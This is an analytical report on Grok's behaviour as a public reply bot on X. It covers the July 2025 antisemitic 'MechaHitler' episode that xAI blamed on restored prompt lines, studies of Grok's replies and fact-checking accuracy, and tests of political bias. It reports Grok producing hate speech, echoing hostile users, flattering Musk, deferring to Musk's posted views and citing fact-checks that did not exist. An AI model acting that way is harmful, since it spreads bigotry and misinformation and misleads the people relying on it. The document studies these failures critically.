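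By July 13, the instruction to distrust the media extended beyond X to chat, where the prompt reproduced in *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025* (2025) told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. An instruction that appears both on X and in chat fits Musk's preferences better than the needs of a public thread.

### July 8, 2025

On Friday, July 4, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". On Sunday evening, xAI added new lines to the published prompts, including one about "politically incorrect" claims. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday, July 7, it updated some of the code that feeds the reply bot. The update mistakenly added 11 instructions that xAI had stopped using.

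By Tuesday the bot was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) describes a widely viewed thread in which Grok claimed to identify a woman in a screenshot and accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children in the Texas floods. Users told Grok it had the wrong person. CBS News reports that it acknowledged the error several times but continued making antisemitic comments, sometimes later in the same conversation. xAI noticed the problem on Tuesday morning and switched the bot off at 3:13 p.m., about 16 hours after the update.

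In a statement on July 12, xAI said that its staff had found the cause through "multiple ablations and experiments". In an ablation, a researcher removes part of a system and checks whether its behavior changes. Here the parts were lines of text, and xAI blamed three of the 11:

- One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- One told it to understand "the tone, context and language of the post" and reflect them in its response.
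- One told it to "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging", without repeating information already in the post.

According to xAI, these lines sometimes made Grok ignore its core values "in order to make the response engaging to the user". xAI said they also made Grok reinforce leanings users had already brought to a thread, including hate speech. xAI wrote the lines itself, and its account is the most direct public link between a request for engagement and Grok's political replies.

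### How the three lines could have worked

A language model writes what its instructions and the preceding text make likely. The line about offending people describes a type of speaker, and in the text that models learn from, people who boast about offending the politically correct probably make bigoted remarks more often than most. Because the line singles out politically correct people, it also gives the rudeness a political direction.

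The tone line required Grok to match the tone of the post it was answering, even when that post was hostile. Public threads make this worse because each of Grok's replies becomes part of the thread. If a user replies with hostility and tags Grok again, Grok then responds to a harsher context.

The engagement line weakened Grok's restraint. An assistant that replies "just like a human" may drop the careful way assistants usually decline requests. Grok also had to avoid repeating the original post. If that post contained an insult, simply agreeing would add nothing, and one of the easiest things to add would be a worse insult. This last point is an inference from the wording, and xAI does not report testing it.

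Some of the eight lines that xAI did not blame also look relevant. One called Grok "maximally based". Another described it as "extremely skeptical" and was almost identical to a line in the reply bot's May prompt. That month, Grok had said that it was "skeptical" of the Holocaust death toll cited by "mainstream sources". The shared wording suggests that the line was not harmless, but does not prove that it caused the reply.

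### What an unchanged model implies

xAI says that the update was "independent of the underlying language model" and that no other service running on its models was affected. The newsletter writer Zvi, in *No, Grok, No*, also noted that all reports so far concerned the public Grok, and that the private one was behaving normally. As in Renault and colleagues' comparison of the reply bot with the API versions, this points to something specific to X, but here xAI also identified a particular change and the hour it took effect.

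Even so, the model itself may have made the failure possible. Zvi doubted that a single line in the prompt could be enough to cause it, and was very confident that adding the line to the prompts of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have caused anything similar. Zvi wrote this before xAI's explanation and had a different line in mind, so it does not directly apply to the restored instructions. But another model might well have refused to follow those instructions too.

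Zvi also quotes Wyatt Walls, who thought Musk's posts suggested that xAI had been fine-tuning Grok. Walls pointed out that two days earlier xAI had removed lines telling Grok to be cautious about X posts and search results. The May prompt had contained a similar warning. Without it, Grok may have been more likely to accept claims in hostile posts, so the removal could have contributed to the failure along with the restored lines. xAI does not mention the removal in its statement.

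The restored lines could explain why Grok's replies became so much more extreme on July 8, but something else must have caused its earlier antisemitic replies. *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'* reports that Grok repeated antisemitic stereotypes about Hollywood between Musk's announcement on Friday and the prompt change on Sunday evening. When a user asked whether a particular group put subversive themes into films, it said yes and pointed to Jewish executives. xAI restored the old instructions more than a day after that change. Grok also blamed deaths in the Texas floods partly on cuts by Trump and Musk, so its replies did not consistently favor the right.

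### The limits of xAI's test

xAI was investigating itself, and it published no figures on how often Grok produced antisemitic replies with or without each line. Those rates matter because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Suppose that, with all 11 lines in place, 5% of Grok's replies in a hostile thread were antisemitic. If xAI's staff removed an irrelevant line and replayed the thread 20 times, there would be a 36% chance of seeing no antisemitic replies at all, and they might wrongly blame that line. They would need 59 replays to reduce this risk to below 5%. The real rate may have been much higher than 5%, which would make the test easier.

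Removing one line at a time can also mislead. If the tone line and the engagement line could each cause the behavior alone, it would continue after either was removed, and neither would appear to be a cause. If the behavior required both lines, removing either would stop it, and each would appear to be a cause even though neither was sufficient alone. xAI does not say whether it tested the lines separately or in combination, so the three lines it identified could be separate causes or parts of one cause. Testing every combination would take only eight versions of the prompt.

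Outsiders could not check xAI's account against the published prompts. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) found that the line about offending people did not appear in their history, and xAI's statement gives the line in two slightly different wordings. Willison called xAI's manual process for publishing prompts inadequate and recommended that the company publish each new prompt automatically when it deploys it.

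The three lines also combine two of the possible explanations for Grok's behavior. The line about offending people fits Musk's reported wish for a more "based" Grok. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* traces the whole controversy to his efforts to build his politics into the model. The tone and engagement lines have no political direction, so with only those two, Grok might have echoed the posts it was replying to, whether left-wing or right-wing. The line about offending people might have made it rude without producing Nazi content if it had been the only one of the three. To work out how much each line contributed, outsiders would need the rates of offensive replies under each combination of lines.

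As with the companions' prompts, it is unclear why xAI wrote "keep it engaging". The line shows that engaging replies were once part of the bot's behavioral target, but not that xAI included them because of an engagement metric.

### Whether a private chat would have gone the same way

Two of the three blamed lines refer to "the post", so they were clearly written for X. In a private chat, the tone line would apply to the user's message. Grok would answer a polite question politely, but it might also agree with a user who held extremist views. Williams and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained models on simulated users' approval. The lines would still be risky in private, and the one about offending people could do harm even without a thread to imitate. But most users would never see the worst results, and each hateful answer would have only one reader.

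A public thread also attracts people who want a bad answer, because it gives them an audience that a private chat doesn't. Zvi points out that users get unlimited attempts to make Grok say something outrageous, and that they can hide instructions in their messages, so a screenshot may not show what prompted a reply. xAI says it switched the bot off because of "increased abusive usage". Musk complained that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

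Imitation does not explain every case. Engadget reports that Grok sometimes made Nazi references unprompted. The historian Angus Johnston objected that Grok had started one of the most widely shared exchanges, in a thread with no earlier bigotry, and had kept going while several users pushed back. If Grok had only been imitating the other people in the thread, their objections should have made its replies milder. It may have been imitating its own earlier posts, or the line about offending people may have had more influence than xAI's explanation implies.

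An experiment could separate these influences by giving the same model a hostile thread or a neutral one, with or without the restored lines. Researchers could run it through the API, with no audience present. The chat app on July 8 had neither the lines nor, in most conversations, a hostile thread, so its normal behavior does not show which of the two mattered. xAI nearly ran part of this experiment when it replayed the posts and threads that had triggered the bad replies, but it was checking its repair and reported only that the problem was resolved.

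### Repairs and later prompts

xAI first said, on July 8, that it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posts on X. It later deleted the restored instructions, reorganized the code around the bot, and added monitoring and pre-release checks. It already had a testing process before the failure. Before connecting a new model to the bot, its staff tested the whole system, including against the range of personas found on X. But the July 7 update changed code, not the model, and xAI does not say whether it went through the same tests.

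The revised prompts that The Decoder quotes told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from X users and the media were biased. They also called for empirical evidence behind politically incorrect claims and allowed Grok to ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer. These instructions discourage Grok from imitating the users it is answering.

By then the reply bot's behavior on X had also affected Grok 4, a newer model, through search. As Willison reports, xAI said on July 15 that when users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the internet and found the "MechaHitler" meme. This happened without any engagement reward and after xAI had deleted the instructions it blamed for the failure. xAI responded by telling the model not to trust outside sources about its own identity.

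Another failure on X followed in November 2025, when Grok began posting extravagant praise of Musk, including a claim that he was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. The Verge's *Grok's Elon Musk worship is getting weird* (2025) reports that this seemed to happen only on X. When the reporter asked the private chatbot to compare the two men, it answered that James had a significantly better physique. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", according to Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*.

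xAI had updated the published prompts three days before The Verge's article. The new version banned "snarky one-liners" and told Grok not to base its responses on beliefs stated by Musk, by xAI or in its own past posts. It contained no obvious reason for the flattery. Either the published prompts were incomplete again, or something else about the deployment on X outweighed them. One question to the private chatbot is a very small test, but the pattern matches July, when the public bot also failed while the private one seemed normal.

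The later lines quoted in these accounts don't include an instruction to be engaging or to match a post's tone, and they ban snarky one-liners, a style that often does well on X. This suggests that xAI dropped engagement and tone-matching from the bot's target. But the published prompts are weak evidence of what the bot's instructions contain now, because the line about offending people was missing from them in July 2025 too, and as of September 2026 xAI had not updated them for ten months.

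## Studies of Grok's public replies on X

Outsiders can read Grok's replies on X, but they cannot be sure which instructions the reply bot now follows. In 2026, three groups of researchers published large studies of these replies. Their data show what people ask Grok to do on X and how much attention its answers get. None of the researchers could see xAI's training rewards or internal metrics, so they can describe how the bot behaves but not the behavior xAI is aiming for.

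### The samples and the requests they miss

*@GROKSET* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest collection, with 182,707 threads and almost 1.1 million posts from March to early October 2025. The researchers searched for Grok's replies in six-hour blocks, took up to 300 conversations from most blocks, then retrieved the posts that led up to each reply.

For *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs searched X minute by minute from March 7 to May 28, 2025, the first months of Grok's public replies. They collected 169,137 requests in many languages, each paired with Grok's answer. Mei and colleagues sampled up to 500 English-language conversations a day for three months from mid-August, taking more from the hours when people used Grok most.

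All three samples started from replies that Grok had posted, so they leave out requests it did not answer. Mei and colleagues estimated from X's own counts that Grok replied to about 62% of posts mentioning "@grok". The other 38% were not necessarily refusals, since some people presumably mention Grok without wanting an answer, and X limited how often non-paying users could call it.

### What people ask for

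People mostly use Grok on X to get information. Mei and colleagues classified 51% of interactions as general information-seeking, 21.7% as fact-checking, 18.9% as requests to support the user's side of an argument, and 13.5% as debates with Grok itself. An interaction could belong to several categories. Bobek and colleagues allowed only one category per request, so their shares are lower: 36.6% for information, 17.8% for verification, 12.5% for debate and 9.9% for humor. Both teams used a language model to assign the categories, and its labels matched those of human coders fairly well.

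*@Grok Is This True?*, by Renault, Mosleh and Rand, gives a much lower figure for fact-checking. It counts 1.67 million English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity's bot between February and September 2025, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. The gap probably comes from different definitions of a fact-checking request. Even so, "is this true?" was the most common message people sent to Grok in its first six months of public replies, according to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception.

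People who start a thread by tagging Grok more often ask for an opinion or something creative, while those who tag it deep in a conversation more often ask for a fact-check or help with an argument.

### How often Grok settles political disputes

Mei and colleagues also assigned Grok one of ten roles in each interaction. The most common was Oracle, a general source of information, at 34.6% of interactions. Grok was an Advocate, which supports the user's side, in 19.4%, and an Adversary, which takes a position against the user, in 12.2%. In 11.2% it was a Truth Arbiter, which judges a disputed claim. It was an Advisor in just 0.6%, although people often use private chatbots for advice.

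Mei and colleagues put politics at 37% of the conversations, and Bobek and colleagues put it at 38%, even though the two teams studied different months and mixes of languages.

Migliarini and colleagues go further and describe Grok as an "authoritative arbiter" in polarizing debates. They base this on the ten most common of the 1,112 topics in their data, which are mostly about politics, wars and social controversies, and on examples such as a user asking Grok to choose among Nigeria's presidential candidates. But a thread's topic doesn't show what the user wanted from Grok, since someone may tag it in a thread about Ukraine only to have a post translated.

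None of the three studies counts political disputes directly, but the figures from Mei and colleagues allow a rough estimate. If Grok played each role as often in political threads as in others, it would be an Advocate, Adversary or Truth Arbiter in a political conversation in about 16% of all interactions (0.428 × 0.37), and a Truth Arbiter in about 4%. The true shares are probably higher, because political users ask for this kind of help more often. For example, Grok was an Advocate 31.4% of the time among users whose profiles suggested an interest in conflicts over political identity. Grok arbitrated disputes of all kinds in 11.2% of interactions, so the share for political disputes cannot be higher than that.

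Studies of private chats have found far fewer requests to settle or win arguments than studies of Grok's public replies have. Distribution through X therefore seems to change what people ask of Grok, and a developer who notices this might write different instructions for the public bot. This change does not show that xAI did so to hold people's attention.

Two members of Mei's team read about 1,000 conversations in context and saw little sycophancy in Grok's replies. Grok often defended its answers when users objected, and apologized when it found it had made a mistake. It was an Adversary more often for users whose profiles expressed patriotism and conservatism (16.9%, compared with 12.2% overall), which one would not expect from a bot built to agree with them. These were the coders' impressions, and they did not test whether Grok gave different users different answers to the same question.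 Migliarini and colleagues found that Grok's replies could also take on a user's hostile tone, though their automatic filter flagged only 0.09% of replies for any kind of offensive language.

### How much attention the replies get

Migliarini and colleagues measured Grok's popularity by comparing its replies with people's replies in the same threads. They excluded each thread's opening post because opening posts usually get far more attention than the replies.

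| Average per post | People | Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 54.5 | 38.8 |
| Reposts | 4.00 | 3.74 |
| Replies | 4.48 | 2.55 |
| Quotes | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Bookmarks | 2.54 | 2.19 |

Grok did worse on every measure except quotes, though the difference in reposts is small enough to be due to chance. Some of these gaps could exist because Grok and people were active in different threads, so the researchers fitted a statistical model that accounts for how popular each thread was. They estimate that Grok's posts get 8.3% fewer likes and 37.5% fewer replies than people's posts in the same thread.

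The percentages come from coefficients of −0.087 and −0.470, which appear to be on a logarithmic scale, since e^(−0.087) is 0.917 and e^(−0.470) is 0.625. Many posts have no likes or replies, and zero has no logarithm, so the researchers presumably added a small constant to each count, which would make the percentages approximate.

The threads that Migliarini and colleagues collected were unusually busy. Grok's replies in them averaged 38.8 likes, about 50 times the average of 0.78 that Mei and colleagues found 48 hours after posting. Migliarini and colleagues acknowledge that their method may favor active or controversial conversations. Mei and colleagues' sample is the better guide to a typical reply. Half of Grok's replies in that sample had 20 or fewer views, 75.2% had no likes and 56.9% had no replies.

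Bobek and colleagues found a median of 44 impressions (times X showed a reply to someone) and a median of zero likes, reposts and replies. Bobek's team included replies in every language and may have recorded views at a different point after posting, so the difference between 44 and 20 does not necessarily mean that interest in Grok fell during 2025.

The small audiences for Grok's public replies are typical of X. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) covers 40 million posts about the 2024 US election, about two-thirds of them replies. The median post had 17 impressions and no likes or replies.

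Most of Grok's replies also appear where few people will see them, and better writing could do little to change that. Mei and colleagues found that users called on Grok a median of 7.8 hours after the opening post, when most of the attention had probably passed. These users also had far fewer followers than the people who started the threads.

### What low engagement says about xAI's aims

These results suggest that xAI has not optimized Grok's public replies well for attention. A bot that was good at drawing people into arguments should get at least as many replies as the people around it. Grok's shortfall is much larger in replies than in likes, although replies keep a thread going and give X more chances to show ads. Migliarini and colleagues suggest that Grok's neutral tone and lack of a social identity put people off, since posts on social media tend to spread through strong emotion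 and group loyalty.

But xAI could have aimed for engagement and still gotten a poor result, because developers do not always get the behavior they train or instruct a model to produce. xAI's account of the July 2025 failure revealed that it had at some point told the bot to keep its replies engaging. Meta trained the twelfth version of its character model to be engaging, but that version reduced the depth of use.

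Comparing Grok with people also cannot show whether an engagement instruction had an effect. Suppose, hypothetically, that Grok would get 50% fewer replies than people without engagement tuning and 37.5% fewer with it. The tuning would have worked, but Grok would still look unpopular. To detect the effect, researchers would need to compare engagement with Grok's replies before and after an instruction change with a known date. *@GROKSET* includes data from before and after July 2025, but its published engagement figures combine the two periods.

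X also decides where each reply appears in a thread. If it ranks Grok's replies below people's, fewer users will see them and fewer will respond, however interesting they are. The engagement model accounts for the thread, but its reported results do not account for how many people saw each post.

A developer might instead care most about the person who asked. In Mei's sample, about 43% of Grok's replies received at least one reply, while only 25% received a like. That reply rate is high for posts with so few viewers, probably because the person who tagged Grok often answered it. A bot that kept this person talking could do well on a measure such as user active seconds even if nearly everyone else ignored it.

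Return visits would be more informative, but the evidence about them is poor. Bobek and colleagues report that 76.8% of users called on Grok just once. Many of these users may be regulars rather than people who tried it and lost interest, because the data are a sample, and a sample misses most of a frequent user's requests. If the sample caught 5% of all requests, someone who had asked Grok ten times would have a 40% chance of appearing in it, and about 79% of such users who appeared would do so only once.

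A lack of replies can be a sign of quality. If someone asks whether a video is real and Grok settles the question, nobody needs to add anything. The shortfall in replies could therefore come from a bot designed to be accurate, or from one that is designed to attract attention but bores people.

### Grok and Perplexity on the same platform

Renault and colleagues' study offers a cleaner comparison because Perplexity's bot replies in the same public threads as Grok, but Perplexity has no stake in how long people stay on X. If ownership of the platform had made Grok less careful with facts, Grok should do noticeably worse than Perplexity's bot.

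Grok's bot agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, compared with 57.7% for Perplexity's. The sample was only 100 posts, so this gap of 3.2 percentage points could easily be chance. Both rates were significantly lower than the 64.0% rate at which the fact-checkers agreed with each other.

Agreement with fact-checkers is an imperfect measure of accuracy because the fact-checkers often disagreed with one another. If every question had a yes-or-no answer and fact-checkers made mistakes independently, 64% agreement among them would mean that each was right about 76% of the time. Even a perfect bot would then agree with them only about 76% of the time. Real posts are more complicated, but the calculation shows why 54.5% agreement does not mean that Grok was wrong about nearly half of them.

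The two bots also contradicted each other less than their 52.6% agreement suggests. On about a third of the posts that both rated, they differed only because at least one gave an answer between true and false. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren had a Perplexity model recheck a sample of Grok's answers from early 2026. The model agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones among the claims it could resolve. This is weaker support for Grok's accuracy than agreement with people would be, because the two companies' models may share some mistakes.

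Renault's team has since revised its study, and Wack and Warren report some of the new figures. On 188 posts rated by three fact-checkers, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. It is unclear from Wack and Warren's summary whether "Grok-3" means the bot on X or the model available to developers through the API. If it means the bot, the gap between Grok and the fact-checkers has shrunk from 9.5 percentage points to 1.4, and most of the evidence that deployment on X made Grok less accurate is gone. If it means the API version, the new figure is consistent with the earlier finding that this version does about as well as people.

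Timing could also explain the advantage of the API versions noted above. The bot had to answer while a story was developing, whereas the researchers presumably questioned the API versions later, after news outlets had checked the facts. If those versions could search the web, or had learned from more recent text, they could have used that reporting. A fair test would give each post to the bot and the API versions at the same time.

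### Who asks, and whose posts they doubt

The people asking Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the opposite was true of Perplexity. Supporters of both parties asked more often about posts by Republicans, and both bots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. Renault and colleagues note that earlier work with professional fact-checkers and panels of ordinary people found the same pattern.

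This is hard to reconcile with a bot that simply protects the side its users or owner favor, but it doesn't rule out a smaller bias. Each bot mostly rated posts that its own users chose, so Grok could be somewhat more lenient toward Republicans than Perplexity is and still rate their posts as inaccurate more often than Democrats' posts.

Wack and Warren collected 47,899 requests from January and February 2026 in which users asked Grok to check a post. Where Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% of the posts true. Some users may have hoped for a "true", but a bot that always agreed with skeptics would have called far more of the posts false, so Grok was not simply confirming the doubts of the people asking.

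Renault and colleagues also showed fact-checks from the two bots to 1,592 people in the United States. The fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. When people knew a fact-check came from Grok, their response depended on their political party, which did not happen with Perplexity. Grok's reputation therefore affects how people respond to its answers, even when they are sound.

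### Whether access to X makes Grok more truthful

SpaceX argues that access to posts on X helps Grok give the most objective answers. If so, Grok should have an advantage over Perplexity when checking posts on X, but the fact-checkers' ratings, the best comparison so far, show none. This test is not decisive, because the companies' models and search tools differ in other ways, and a weakness elsewhere in Grok could be offsetting a benefit from X.

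Access to X can also mislead Grok directly. In October 2025, the news channel MSNBC showed a video of a "No Kings" protest, and Grok told users that the footage dated from 2017. Grok cited "multiple fact-checks" that did not exist and a note from Community Notes, X's program for user-written corrections beneath posts. But other contributors had not approved the proposed note, according to That's Nonsense's *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on “fact Checking AI”*. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, and the BBC confirmed that the video was from October, Columbia Journalism Review reports. Grok corrected itself two days later. It would probably not have made this mistake without access to X's unapproved notes.

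Observers have found some of Grok's worst failures in breaking news, where X's posts should help most. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes a conflict in which fake footage of strikes and recycled images flooded social media. Indicator, which runs a public tracker of fact-checking requests to Grok, judges that Grok may be right more often than wrong across many posts, but strongly advises against trusting it on fast-moving news and images of conflict. These failures show that access to current posts is not enough to make Grok reliable, though they don't show that it would do better without X, because such events are difficult for any assistant.

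Users often cannot tell what evidence Grok bases its verdicts on. Wack and Warren found that only 30.4% of its answers named a source or gave a link, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches and the rest cited no evidence. The short format of public replies may partly explain this, though a link takes up little space.

Community Notes provide another check on Grok's accuracy. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* found that both bots mostly agreed with the notes but rated as true between 21% and 28% of the posts that notes called misleading. Not all of these verdicts were mistakes, because a post can state a correct figure and still mislead people about what it means. Among notes on posts that Grok had judged true, Wack and Warren found that 37.4% objected to framing, missing context, outdated information or minor details without disputing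 the main claim.

Most posts that users question have no note to compare with Grok's answer. Only 3.3% of the posts in Wack and Warren's final sample displayed one. Bobek and colleagues found that when a post did receive a helpful note, the first arrived a median of 21 hours after posting, and in 85.7% of such cases someone had already called on Grok. Grok's median response time was under three minutes.

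Grok may also be reducing the supply of Community Notes. In a working paper described by Indicator, Zhou and Hou used Community Notes activity from the three months before Grok's public replies began to project activity for the next three months. Users requested, wrote and rated fewer notes than projected. Other changes on X could have contributed, and Bobek and colleagues found no significant link between how many people used Grok to question a post and whether the post later received a helpful note. But if people do ask Grok instead of writing notes, Grok will have fewer human corrections to draw on when it searches X.

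## Political answers: company policies and comparative tests

Grok's public replies are a poor guide to its political lean, because X's users choose which questions it answers and which posts it checks. Newspapers and researchers have therefore put fixed sets of political questions to Grok and to standalone assistants. If Grok's answers lean one way, the cause could be instructions that reflect Musk's views, the posts Grok finds on X, or an effort to please X's users. Engagement metrics would matter mainly through the last of these. No single test can detect all three causes.

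### What the companies say they want

xAI commits Grok to "political neutrality" and to being "maximally truth-seeking", according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. The two aims can conflict, since an accurate answer will sometimes favor one side. In OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), the company rules out political bias "in any direction" and says ChatGPT should be objective by default, with the user in control.

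That control matters for political answers. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* pairs default objectivity with "strong user controls". Schaul's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026), a Washington Post article, quotes the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying in 2023 that the solution was personalization, because "neutral" means different things to different people. OpenAI's approach therefore leaves room for political answers to vary between users, although ChatGPT has no social network behind it.

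Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic trains Claude not to sway people on "high-stakes political questions" or imply that one ideology is superior. The company also built an automated test of even-handedness, which scores how well a model presents and engages with opposing views and tracks how often it refuses to answer. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) gives scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for two Claude models, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4.

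Anthropic designed this test and used a Claude model as a grader, so Claude's score deserves some caution. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check with GPT-5 as the grader and notes that the two graders may weigh the criteria differently. But Anthropic had no reason to favor Grok, which finished near the top. The model from the other company with a social network finished last, so owning a network does not predict how even-handed a company's model will be.

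When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said that leading models had historically leaned left on debated topics because of the text available on the internet. It said it wanted to remove this bias, and reported that Llama 4 gave answers with a strong political lean half as often as Llama 3.3 and about as often as Grok. Anthropic's much lower score for Llama 4 does not necessarily contradict Meta's report, because a model can avoid strong opinions and still write a better essay for one side than for the other.

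In August 2025, Meta settled Robby Starbuck's lawsuit over a false claim its chatbot made about him and took him on as an adviser. The lawsuit explains his hiring better than any measure of user behavior does. By September 2026, Meta's default consumer model was Muse Spark, according to ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), so the claims and scores for Llama 4 describe an older product.

All of these companies also face pressure from the US government. President Trump signed an order saying that AI models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and Fortune reports that his administration's purchasing rules have made complaints of bias a business risk. *Grok за республиканцев, GPT за демократов* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission has proposed treating ideological bias as a possible unfair practice. A company that moved its assistant to the right after 2024 might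 therefore have been responding to the government more than to its users.

### Changes to Grok's instructions in 2025

Grok's "white genocide" replies in May 2025 came from a change to its system prompt. According to The Decoder, a staff member acting alone had added a warning on the subject. xAI said at the time that the edit was an instruction for the reply bot to give a particular answer on a political topic, and that it broke company rules. xAI soon disabled the edit. It also published its prompts and promised to prevent employees from changing them without review and to monitor the bot around the clock.

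If that account is accurate, the episode is weak evidence of xAI's own behavioral target, because the company had not approved the edit. It does show that one employee could change the bot's political behavior across X.

Later changes followed complaints from Musk. In June, Grok told a user that right-wing violence in the United States "tends to be more deadly", a claim that several studies support. After another user complained, Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) describes a similar case, in which Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilization. Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and Grok's answer changed to low fertility rates, a longstanding concern of his.

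On July 6, xAI told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated. Followed strictly, this instruction would rule out any claim that lacked evidence. But by using the phrase "politically incorrect", xAI also signaled to the model that it wanted more claims of that kind, much as it had with the older line about offending people in the July 8 failure. Two days after the change, Fortune (2025) reported that Grok had called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. xAI withdrew the instruction after the July 8 failure, but on July 15 it restored a prompt that allowed such claims.

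That month, people also noticed that Grok 4 sometimes checked what Musk had said on a subject before answering, as heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"* reports. When Willison asked it to say in one word whether it supported Israel or the Palestinians, it searched X for Musk's posts. xAI explained on July 15 that the model had reasoned that it had no opinions because it was an AI, but had looked for the company's or Musk's views because xAI had made it. xAI changed the prompt to require answers based on Grok's independent analysis.

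On this account, Grok needed only to identify Musk as its owner and find his posts through search to copy his views. A standalone assistant could look up its chief executive's opinions in the same way, but few executives post about politics as often as Musk, and Grok has unusually direct access to his posts. Distribution through X may therefore have brought Musk's views into Grok's answers without any metric or deliberate instruction.

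### Replaying Grok's old instructions

The New York Times tested how changes to the system prompt affected Grok's answers. Its reporters used the API to ask Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, and repeated the test with system prompts that xAI had used at different times. If the underlying model stays the same, any consistent difference in the answers must come from the prompts.

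By July 11, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). About a third of the answers had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination.

These counts alone are weak evidence of an overall move to the right. If 21 of the 41 answers moved right and 14 moved left, for example, a split at least that uneven would happen about 31% of the time if each change were equally likely to go either way. The clustering by topic is harder to attribute to chance. It also fits poorly with the idea that Musk can dictate Grok's politics, since he is at least as outspoken on social issues as on taxes.

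Individual answers show the effect of the instructions more clearly. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer under the May 16 prompt because it lacked "neutral statistics". Under the July 6 prompt, it said the left had been associated with more violent incidents. Musk had complained about Grok's answer on this subject between the two prompts, so his preferences are the most likely explanation for the change.

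Another example in The Decoder's article probably overstates the change. On July 8, Grok said there were "potentially infinite" genders, and by July 11 it said there were only two. According to heise online, xAI's first update after the antisemitic posts had moved Grok's answers sharply to the left, and the company reversed this within days. The July 8 answer may therefore have come from an unusually left-leaning version.

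The reporters also tested what they called "Unprompted Grok", a version for businesses that runs without these editorial instructions. Its answers to the same questions were much more neutral and similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. The Decoder concludes that the slant of the public Grok came from deliberate choices "tailored to a specific audience on X". The comparison supports the claim that the choices were deliberate, but it can't show whom xAI had in mind, because an instruction written to please Musk would affect the answers in the same way as one written to please X's users.

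The order of events suggests that Musk drove the changes, but X's users also played a part. heise online notes that users repeatedly criticize Grok's answers in public and that Musk responds to them personally. In the dispute over political violence, a user complained before Musk did. X may therefore influence Grok's target simply by showing Grok's answers to people who can complain to Musk. Users who complain are unlikely to be typical, and an engagement metric would at least count those who don't.

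The replay is a limited test of what people saw on X. The Times could use only prompts it knew about, and xAI's published record omitted at least one line that was active on July 8. A list of survey questions also cannot reproduce a hostile thread.

Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes a test of seven chatbots with political quizzes, in which only Grok changed noticeably as politics in Washington shifted. This makes it less likely that pressure from the government or the market caused the change, because the same pressure should have changed the other chatbots as well.

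### The Washington Post's test of six models

In June 2026 the Washington Post asked six models a set of policy questions, such as whether the United States should keep the 2010 Supreme Court ruling that loosened limits on corporate election spending. Researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford had written the questions for an earlier study. The Post reached the models through APIs, told them to use at most 30 words, and had a reporter judge whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments, or both. It asked each question five times to check that the answers were stable.

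OpenAI's GPT-5.5 presented only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* puts the share at 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50% for Arya, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini presented both sides the rest of the time. Grok gave more purely right-leaning answers than any other model, but its purely left-leaning answers outnumbered them.

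Arya belongs to Gab, a right-wing social network that says it built the model with "conservative principles". Like Grok, Arya has an owner with openly stated political aims and a social network, yet it still leaned left. An owner's wishes are evidently not enough to remove the lean that a model picks up in training. The Post's test may also have missed some of the owners' influence, because it used a different system prompt from the ones in the consumer versions of Grok and Arya.

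Grok's purely right-leaning answer on trans rights matches Musk's public position, and The Decoder sees this as a sign of deliberate intervention. That is possible, but it is only one answer. Grok gave at least two purely right-leaning answers, and Musk has strong opinions on many of the topics, so some agreement with him would be unsurprising even without intervention.

OpenAI and Google said they could not reproduce the Post's results, and Anthropic objected that people do not normally use Claude this way. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?*, an independent replication, tested how much the instructions affected the results. With the Post's own prompt, GPT-5.5 gave results similar to the Post's, and Claude's left-only share was 38.0%. The share fell for both models as the replication removed conditions one by one.

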